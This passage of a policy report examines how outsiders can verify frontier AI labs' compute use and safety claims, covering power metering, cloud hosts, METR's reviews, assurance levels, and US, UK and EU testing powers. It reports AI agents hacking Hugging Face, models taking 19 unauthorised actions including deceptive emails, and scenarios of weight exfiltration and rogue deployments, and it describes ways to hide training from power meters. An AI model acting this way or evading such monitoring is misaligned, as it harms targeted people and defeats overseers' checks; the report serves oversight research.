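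The best disguise tested was to vary the amount of work in each step. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute checks, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result. All the power data came from a model of a data centre, so the method still needs to be tested at a real one. Swings in power use can cause trouble for the electricity grid, so data centres also have an innocent reason to smooth them out, and good smoothing might hide the rhythm of training in the meter readings.

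Power is much less useful for measuring the amount of computation. If *r* is the energy per operation, *F* the number of operations per second and *P*₀ the power used for everything else, then total power is *P* = *rF* + *P*₀. The meter measures only *P*. An operator can lower *r* by changing the number format or the chip's voltage, and then do more operations per second with the same power.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much work could be hidden from a power meter on A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's maximum capacity in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format. One work schedule they tested hid at least 41%. The tightest extra checks and restrictions lowered the upper limit on hidden work to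 5.9%. An inspector should therefore estimate the size of a run from chips and hours, and use power mainly to check what kind of work the chips were doing.

Even telling training from serving may get harder for a host. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the difference between the two may fade as development methods change. Labs now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems and rewarding its successful attempts. While the model produces those attempts, its chips do much the same work as they would for a paying user.

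### One host or several

The strongest argument for an exclusive host is that it can count all the computing a lab rents from the cloud. Microsoft was OpenAI's only host until January 2025, so an inspector could have used Microsoft's billing records to put an upper limit on nearly all the computing OpenAI rented. OpenAI and Anthropic now both use several hosts, so an inspector who wants a total for either lab must collect records from every host and check that no host is missing. Anthropic's stock-market filing helps because it names the company's largest suppliers, but a lab that has not filed to sell shares may publish no such list.

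A central reporting body would provide most of the same benefit without exclusivity. Each host would report large jobs under a code that identified the customer, and the body would add up each customer's jobs. Seferis and Fist think this is manageable because they expect fewer than ten cloud providers to be able to host frontier training. Persuading hosts to share records directly with each other would be harder, because the size and timing of a run could reveal when a lab planned to release its next model, and some hosts sell competing models.

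Confidentiality also limits what a host can do alone. Heim and colleagues found that hosts' terms generally prevent them from looking at customers' code or data without permission, except to keep the service running or comply with the law. They suggest a host could report only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would protect customers, but it would let the host decide whether to report a company that might be its largest customer.

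Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a host and a lab with close financial ties have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports, and they call for extra outside scrutiny in such cases. Exclusivity makes the problem worse because no other host has records that could expose a false report. If a lab trains copies of a model at two hosts, both hosts' records should show the traffic between the copies, so one host would have trouble hiding its part alone.

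Exclusivity is useful mainly when there is no central reporting and the host is honest. If hosts had to report large jobs, the number of hosts would probably matter much less than whether anyone checked the reports.

All of this works differently when a lab owns its data centres, as Google and Meta do and Anthropic plans to. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to apply to a company's internal computing, but the company would then be reporting on itself and would control the software that takes readings from the chips. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would then need protected hardware to stop the operator from replacing real readings with false ones.

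A regulator could learn little from outside the building. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a steady load of 10 megawatts does not identify an AI data centre, because factories, hospitals and universities can use as much. The largest AI sites draw far more and are easy to find in satellite images, but the images do not show whether the chips inside are training a model or serving one. To find that out without relying on the company, the regulator would need permission to install its own meter.

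## What outside auditors have been allowed to see

Outside evaluators have so far worked almost entirely from material that labs chose to give them. The best-documented examples come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for this work but gets free use of the labs' models. It lists its evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships with those companies. It tested DeepSeek's and Qwen's models without company involvement, which was possible because anyone can download their weights.

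### What METR received from Anthropic

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR worked on its response from 20 August to 28 October. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the full report, including passages it planned to hide from the public, and a critique by its internal reviewers. Anthropic also supplied samples from its alignment tests and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below the company's threshold for dangerous autonomy.

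METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny. One assumption concerned the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may keep the intentions but stop writing them down, which makes its reasoning less useful as a warning sign. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

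That exchange is good evidence that outside questions can lead a lab to correct its account, but METR still depended on Anthropic's own investigation for the corrected answer. METR tried to test the checklist by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's replies, but managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. It also received Anthropic's estimates of the growth in "effective compute" between models, but could not verify them directly. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the gains from better algorithms. A host's billing records could have helped METR check the amount of computation, but not the gains from better algorithms.

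The next sabotage review was quicker. Anthropic shared its report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, METR returned a draft review two weeks later, and it submitted the final text for Anthropic's approval on 4 March. By then the model had been public for weeks. The evidence listed in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) includes five passages redacted from the public version, another internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR considered the redactions reasonable, but thought Anthropic could publish part of one with little downside.

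Some of the answers revealed weaknesses that the report had left out. Anthropic had scanned its training environments, the tasks on which it trains the model, for incentives to seek power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them and that staff had done a basic check of those. It also said that one published test of covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults.

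METR was harsher about another Anthropic report from February 2026, which argued that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had cited a staff survey and counted one missing answer as negative. METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion, partly because of its own tests of the model.

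METR staff had very different access in two reviews for Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Other METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up its research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

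The team at Anthropic could compare the private and public versions of the August report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version put the speed-up from AI at less than double. In private, Anthropic's central estimate was just below double, and it considered a higher figure, above double, plausible. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public version would have had little reason to suspect that the margin was so small.

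### OpenAI's models and Apollo Research

OpenAI seems to have given METR more access to working models and fewer internal documents. For GPT-5 in August 2025, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped it judge whether the model was deliberately underperforming. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to an assurance checklist made the evaluators more confident in their results. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR could query the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards, and read the raw chain of thought (METR, 2026). OpenAI also provided a setup guide and updated answers to an earlier questionnaire.

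METR has also studied unreleased models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its first Frontier Risk Report drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Three researchers then worked on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR believes a full investigation of the causes could take weeks or months. Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

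Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme and deceive, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock and colleagues. Apollo had also tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, and METR, another evaluator, received permission to discuss the results with Apollo during the 2025 sabotage review. A lab can therefore influence whether its evaluators discuss their results with each other.

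### Who decides what the public reads

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, as well as its GPT-5.6 Sol post. For the GPT-5 report, Sato of METR said the group had cut details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato said the cuts didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone.

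Anthropic could have vetoed the whole Opus 4.6 review. In the end, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the model's training had changed. Anthropic also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if none appeared. These facts and METR's critical verdict in May suggest that labs have tolerated real criticism. However, the published reviews are a biased sample, because the public might never hear of one that a lab blocked early.

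METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic gave it unusually deep access, but the public saw little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators could still share their main conclusions about risk and disclose whether important findings depended on redacted material. This is much better than undisclosed editing, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

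Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of those developers also host its models and invest in it. FTC staff found that labs had shown some cloud hosts parts of their core technology, so a competitor may already know some of the redacted information.

| Review | Access to the model | Time | Internal material | Redactions and right to publish |
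|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5 | Included the model's reasoning | Published 7 August 2025 | Checklist answers | OpenAI reviewed the text; METR cut some details |
| METR, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | METR's separate tests | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal critique, test samples, checklist answers, one interview | Anthropic reviewed the text and changed nothing |
| METR, Claude Opus 4.6 | METR's separate tests | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | Unredacted report, internal critique, written answers | Anthropic had a veto; METR reworded one point |
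| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Final and "railfree" versions, with raw reasoning | Published 26 June 2026 | Setup guide, questionnaire answers | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, August 2026 risk report | None for this review | Published 20 October 2026 | Internal version of the report | Anthropic had a veto and made no redactions |
| METR, speed of Anthropic's research | Free use of models, mostly to analyse data | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | Private risk report, internal data, about fifteen interviews | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence; METR could disclose this |

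### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. Auditors at the two lower levels can find mistakes and negligence but largely assume the lab is not deceiving them, while those at the two higher levels also look for deception.

| Level | Time | What the auditor receives | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
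|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with its chain of thought and safety filters that the auditor can switch off; written statements about training | Any intentional concealment; undisclosed systems or training runs | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; compute records; interviews across the company | Sophisticated fraud; problems in anything the auditor did not sample | $1 million or more |
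| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware attestation; tamper-evident logs; short-notice inspections of buildings; several independent audit teams | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

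Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's 2025 sabotage review among the first AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 with heavy investment in the methods. They call their cost estimates loose.

The paper also reported that evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data, model internals, chains of thought or even basic documentation about training and deployment. Staff of METR and Apollo Research are among its many authors, so it draws on first-hand experience, but evaluators have an interest in wider access.

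Part of that finding is now out of date. METR has since read the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol and several unpublished risk reports, and it held about fifteen staff interviews in 2026, up from one in 2025. The finding about training data and model internals still seems to hold. METR's lists of evidence for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol include no training data, weights or activations. Bot Mutiny mentions none in its account of METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic either, though the redactions make it hard to be sure.

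Those eleven weeks resemble an AAL-2 audit in length and in the use of interviews and compute data, but METR was measuring the pace of research. An AAL-2 auditor would also repeat some of the lab's safety tests and check that the audited model is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking this with a statistical signature, a pattern in a model's answers that identifies the model. An auditor could probably check a host's managed service the same way, by buying access as an ordinary customer and comparing its answers with those from the lab's own copy.

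An auditor at the highest level, AAL-4, would need much more from the host, including unannounced visits to buildings and destructive tests on sample chips to look for tampering. A lab that rents its computing could not approve such inspections alone, because the buildings and chips belong to its host or to other companies. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. This is fair to a lab that refuses, but less so to one whose host refuses after the lab has agreed.

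### Access levels and the 20-day period

While the assurance levels describe confidence in an audit's conclusions, Charnock and colleagues, also writing in January 2026, grade what an evaluator receives when testing a model for dangerous abilities. They consider access to the model, information about it and time for testing, and combine these into three access levels.

At Access Level 1, the evaluator has black-box access, which includes versions of the model without safety training, its chain of thought and the ability to turn off filters. The lab also supplies limited information, such as the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model), the dual-use topics in the training data and short statements about its own test results. Level 2 adds grey-box methods, including fine-tuning and access to the probabilities of possible next words. The lab also describes in detail how it ran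 its tests. At Level 3, the evaluator has white-box access, a detailed breakdown of the training data and the lab's full test reports. Charnock and colleagues found no case of an outside evaluator trying white-box access on a closed model.

Charnock and colleagues match these levels to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that AI developers can sign. The code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". They equate these terms with Levels 1, 2 and 3, and treat Level 1 as the minimum for companies that have signed.

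The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and evaluation methods. Charnock and colleagues read this as a minimum at Levels 1 and 2. At Level 3 they call for more than 20 days, because evaluators would use experimental methods and have more material to study. They presume that "most" covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but they acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation. A lab could read the word differently.

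Practice had fallen well short of this standard. Outside evaluators had about a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, and Charnock and colleagues found no company that had allowed more than 20 business days. METR's longer reviews do not show that labs now meet the standard before release, because Opus 4.6 was already public when METR reviewed it and the eleven-week study covered Anthropic's research as a whole.

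A longer evaluation period also has drawbacks. The lab may keep changing the model, so evaluators could spend four weeks on a version that customers never use. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so four weeks would be about a quarter of that interval.

### How often the reviews mention the host

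Four of METR's reviews list their sources clearly enough to count: those of Opus 4 and 4.1, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the misalignment section of the August 2026 report. None lists a cloud provider as a source of evidence. The two sabotage reviews also make no recommendation about obtaining a cloud provider's records.

This gap matters because some of the dangers METR assessed would involve the host's machines. In one scenario from the Opus 4.6 report, the model copies its weights to computers outside Anthropic's control. In another, it keeps an unauthorised copy of itself running inside the company. A host's records of outgoing data and chip use could provide independent evidence about both. METR agreed with Anthropic that each scenario added little risk, which was probably reasonable for a model with Opus 4.6's limits. The same conclusion about a more capable model would need stronger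 evidence.

METR once came close to addressing cloud partnerships, when it wanted Anthropic's assessment to depend explicitly on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, since another developer might have weaker safeguards against sabotage. Several of Anthropic's cloud hosts are major AI developers, so an auditor checking METR's condition would have to ask them how they use Claude themselves.

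### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign*, describes a one-page document that asks for four layers of safety controls but sets no penalties or timetable. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it.

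Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the dates that the signatories and the government's AI task force set on 3 December. Each company has agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each has also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

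The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. But the commitments with deadlines do not specify what an auditor may see or publish, or when the audit must finish. All the commitments are voluntary, and a company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm for a few weeks of black-box tests.

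### What a lab's auditor could get from a host

If Anthropic hires an auditor under the accord, the auditor's contract will bind Anthropic but not Amazon. OpenAI's auditor would have the same problem with Microsoft and with Oracle, which supplies OpenAI with computing at the Abilene site and did not sign the accord. Google and SpaceX did sign, and both supply computing to Anthropic. But each promised to hire its own auditor, and none of the dated commitments requires a company to open its hosting records to another company's auditor.

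The auditor could still learn a good deal through the lab's cloud account. A cloud customer can normally download its bills, a list of the machines it rents and a record of which of its users opened which files. The lab could share these without the cloud provider's help, unless a confidentiality clause covered them. Ideally, the auditor would watch an employee download them, so that the lab had less opportunity to edit them first.

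Even the lab has no access to some records, including those of what the host's administrators do, many of the host's chip readings, and the prompts that customers send through Bedrock. The auditor would have to ask the host for these, and the host could refuse. Financial auditors similarly rely on outside parties when they check a client's cash, commonly writing to the client's bank to confirm the balance. Brundage and colleagues include inquiries to outside parties among an auditor's possible sources. Even a short letter from Amazon confirming how many chips Anthropic had rented, and when, would give the auditor a check on the lab's own figures.

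Hosts also commission audits of their own security and usually share the reports with customers under a confidentiality agreement. These reports might reassure an auditor that the host generally restricts what its administrators can access, but they would not show whether anyone had opened a particular model's files.

A host that made no promise might still cooperate. METR names Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, so Amazon has some experience with outside reviewers. But Amazon also develops its own models, and it may be more willing to let a reviewer assess those than to open its hosting records to an auditor hired by a customer.

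## Government evaluation agreements and legal powers

A government can inspect a lab's model if the lab agrees or a law requires it. American and British testing of frontier models depends almost entirely on the labs' agreement. The European Union has been able to compel access since 2 August 2026, but its powers apply to the company that provides the model, which is usually the lab rather than the cloud host.

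### Agreements in the United States

The main American evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. MeriTalk reports that the center has since renegotiated both to reflect the administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that Meta had not signed by 24 June, when the White House was pressing it to join.

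These agreements let CAISI test models before and after public release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on unreleased models. Labs often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and staff from other agencies can take part. But NIST announced no right to examine weights, logs or training records, and published no terms on confidentiality or who may release the results.

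Three of the five companies (Google, Microsoft and xAI's owner, SpaceX) are also hosts. Amazon, another host, is not one of the five. The three signed as developers of their own models, and NIST announced no requirement for Microsoft to help CAISI examine an OpenAI model or for Google to produce records of Anthropic's computing. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint work on datasets and testing methods, which is useful research but does not give CAISI access to a data centre.

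### Agreements in Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to demand a model either. The British government signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. The third, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, is dated 11 December 2025 and signed by the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

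The memorandum promises AISI "priority technical access" to Google DeepMind's frontier models, which could mean anything from an early account on an interface to permission to read the models' activations. Digital Watch's *UK partners with DeepMind to boost AI innovation* describes the memorandum as not legally binding, so AISI could complain if Google gave it too little access but probably could not sue.

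AISI has a separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which provides for shared data and joint publications, according to UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. One of its first subjects is how to monitor a model's chain of thought, which *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) presents as foundational safety research. The plan for joint publications does not settle whether AISI may publish an unfavourable test result against Google's wishes.

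| Agreement | Date | Access before release | Confidentiality | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI with Anthropic and with OpenAI | August 2024, later renegotiated | Yes | Terms unpublished | Terms unpublished |
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | 5 May 2026 | Yes | Terms unpublished; testing can be classified | Terms unpublished |
| UK government with Anthropic and with OpenAI | February and July 2025 | General cooperation with AISI | Unclear | Unclear |
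| UK government with Google DeepMind | 11 December 2025 | "Priority technical access", with no stated period | Unclear | Joint papers under a separate research memorandum |
| AISI with Microsoft | Probably May 2026 | Research on testing methods and safeguards | Unclear | Unclear |

The two institutes' predecessors also agreed in 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. CAISI has since renegotiated its agreements with the labs, and it is not publicly known whether the new agreements allow it to give the UK institute access to a model.

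### Where the tests run

If evaluators reach a model through the lab's ordinary interface, their questions go to machines that usually belong to a cloud provider. That may be acceptable for a test of everyday coding, but it is a problem for a test about nuclear weapons because the questions alone could reveal what a government knows.

CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the models will be tested there, though NIST's wording would also allow unclassified tests. Neither CAISI nor AISI appears to have announced whose cloud it uses. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all run separate data centres for secret American government work, so a classified test could easily take place on machines owned by one of the lab's hosts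 or by a competitor.

Azure's exclusive rights to OpenAI's API could have complicated government safety tests, because until October 2025 they had no announced exception for national security agencies. But the rights may not have covered free safety tests, which are not clearly sales, and there is no public evidence that they ever prevented one.

A British test in July 2026 partly shows how much an institute can control. AISI was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the models internet access and turned off key safety classifiers, and the models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). AISI is now building stricter network controls. It evidently ran the tools and connections around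 the models, but the weights could still have been on machines the labs rented.

### Who may publish the results

AISI disclosed those 19 actions within weeks, although the actions embarrassed two labs whose cooperation it needs. CAISI has become much quieter. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented a new executive order. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. In November the Associated Press found that the centre was still not publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026).

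Whether CAISI can publish its results may depend less on the labs' contracts than on the White House. Even if every agreement gave CAISI a full right to publish, the US government could keep the results secret.

The centre is also poorly placed to resist. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to that office because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to please the industry. Supporters think the move could bring the centre more attention and money.

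### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a second voluntary route and gave a group of departments 60 days to prepare two things.

The first was a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are covered after consulting other officials. NIST only has to be consulted about the work, even though its own centre, CAISI, was already testing models. The Journal reported that some officials thought the order gave CAISI's job to somebody else.

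The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive it early. The order mentions protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insiders misusing their access.

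The order allows the government up to 30 days of access before the date when the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners. News reports usually count the 30 days back from public release instead. Under the order, if a lab planned to supply electricity companies on 1 October and the public on 1 November, officials could have the model from 1 September. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

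Under the order, none of this may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. It doesn't mention cloud providers, logs or training records.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed its framework for testing AI models on time, but would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing the next day. After the briefing, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*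 (2026).

What outsiders know comes mainly from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives these terms:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. It defines neither phrase clearly.
- It excludes open models and says that nothing in it restricts them after release.
- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it.
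- Employees have limited access to the model during that time.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. The government is then more likely to test what customers will use, but companies have less time to fix any problems the testers find.

The reported terms on storage and logging matter most for hosts. If the "high-security environment" is a government data centre, the lab has to move its weights there, and the host's administrators may have no part in the review. If it is the lab's usual rented machines under tighter rules, a complete log of who accessed the model would have to include the host's administrators. It is unclear from accounts of the framework which arrangement applies, or whether a host has to sign anything.

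The limit on employees is also ambiguous. Nolan thinks it probably applies to the lab's own staff, who then could not freely use their newest model while officials examined it. This could reduce the risk from models that labs use internally before release, a risk that many earlier proposals did not address. But the limit might not cover a cloud host's engineers.

News reports differ on whether the text was final. Reuters described the tests as final on 3 August, but Forlini (2026) wrote a day later that companies had come to Washington to review a draft. The White House official who spoke to Rozen (2026) for *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* gave no immediate details of how the government would measure models or report the results.

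### Complaints about the secrecy

A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies attended the briefing. Smaller labs and developers of open models worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Some companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. Semafor pointed out that companies left out of the briefings might have to decide whether to join a scheme without being able to read it.

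Exclusion could also help smaller developers, since they would face fewer delays than the leading ones. But, as Nolan notes, it leaves out the open Chinese models that most worry Washington. An early-access framework would add little for models that are already public, but it could have helped with open models that had not yet been released.

The criticism came from people who otherwise disagree. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, said a rulebook known only to the companies "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, feared secret "de facto licensing". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge.

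The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director has power over both the standard and the decision about which models meet it, and nobody outside checks for mistakes. Its author, Mingyan (Iris) Liu, proposes that government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the standards, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI labs. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

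Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but there is little reason to withhold the rules on access, storage and reporting. Publishing those rules would let outsiders see whether the government expects anything from a cloud host.

### American powers to compel

Stan notes that the administration's newer commitments, including the White House accord of September 2026, are also voluntary. By contrast, the 2023 executive order used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to require labs to report their largest training runs and safety test results, but President Trump later revoked the order.

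Agencies still have general investigative powers, including the one the FTC used to issue its 2024 orders. The FTC sent those orders to hosts as well as labs, so an American agency can get at least documents and written answers directly from hosts when the law lets it question any company.

### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also test for serious dangers and reduce them. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and uses them through its AI Office.

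A typical inquiry would go through several steps:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission asks the provider for the technical documentation that the Act requires, or for any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
2. If that information is not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests.
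3. For that evaluation, the Commission can request access to the model through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".
4. Under Article 93, it can then require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A provider that refuses information or access, or gives incorrect or misleading answers, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

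Article 92 of the EU AI Act does not mention model weights, but its wording is broad enough to support a request for white-box access. The Commission would have to justify that request and protect the lab's trade secrets. It could ask for a restricted research interface, which would probably be easier to defend than a demand for a copy of the weights.

The powers are weaker for models that a lab uses only internally. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A lab could therefore dispute a request to inspect an unreleased model, even if its staff had used the model for months.

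### Who counts as the provider

The provider is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to another company's online repository remains the provider. By the same logic, Anthropic should remain the provider of Claude when Amazon sells it through Bedrock, even though Anthropic cannot enter the account where that copy runs.

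Under the guidelines, a host that modifies a model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than one-third of the computation used to train the original. The imaginary lab's training run took about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so Host B would have to use more than about 5 × 10²⁵ on further training, or another 30 days on all 50,000 chips. Ordinary fine-tuning and converting the weights to a different number format both use far less. Either can change how a model behaves, so Host B could alter the model in ways that matter for safety without becoming a provider.

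When Microsoft builds an OpenAI model into Copilot, the two companies have different duties. Microsoft is the provider of Copilot, the AI system, and OpenAI is the provider of the model inside it. National authorities supervise most AI systems. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to help obtain that information.

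The EU AI Act makes a company that puts its name on someone else's high-risk AI system responsible as its provider, but it has no equally explicit rule for a company that puts its name on an unmodified model. It is therefore less clear whether a host is responsible as the provider when a licence lets it sell a lab's model as its own. A host can become responsible if the lab has clearly ruled out European distribution and the host brings the model to Europe anyway as part of a product.

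### Whether an EU order can reach the host

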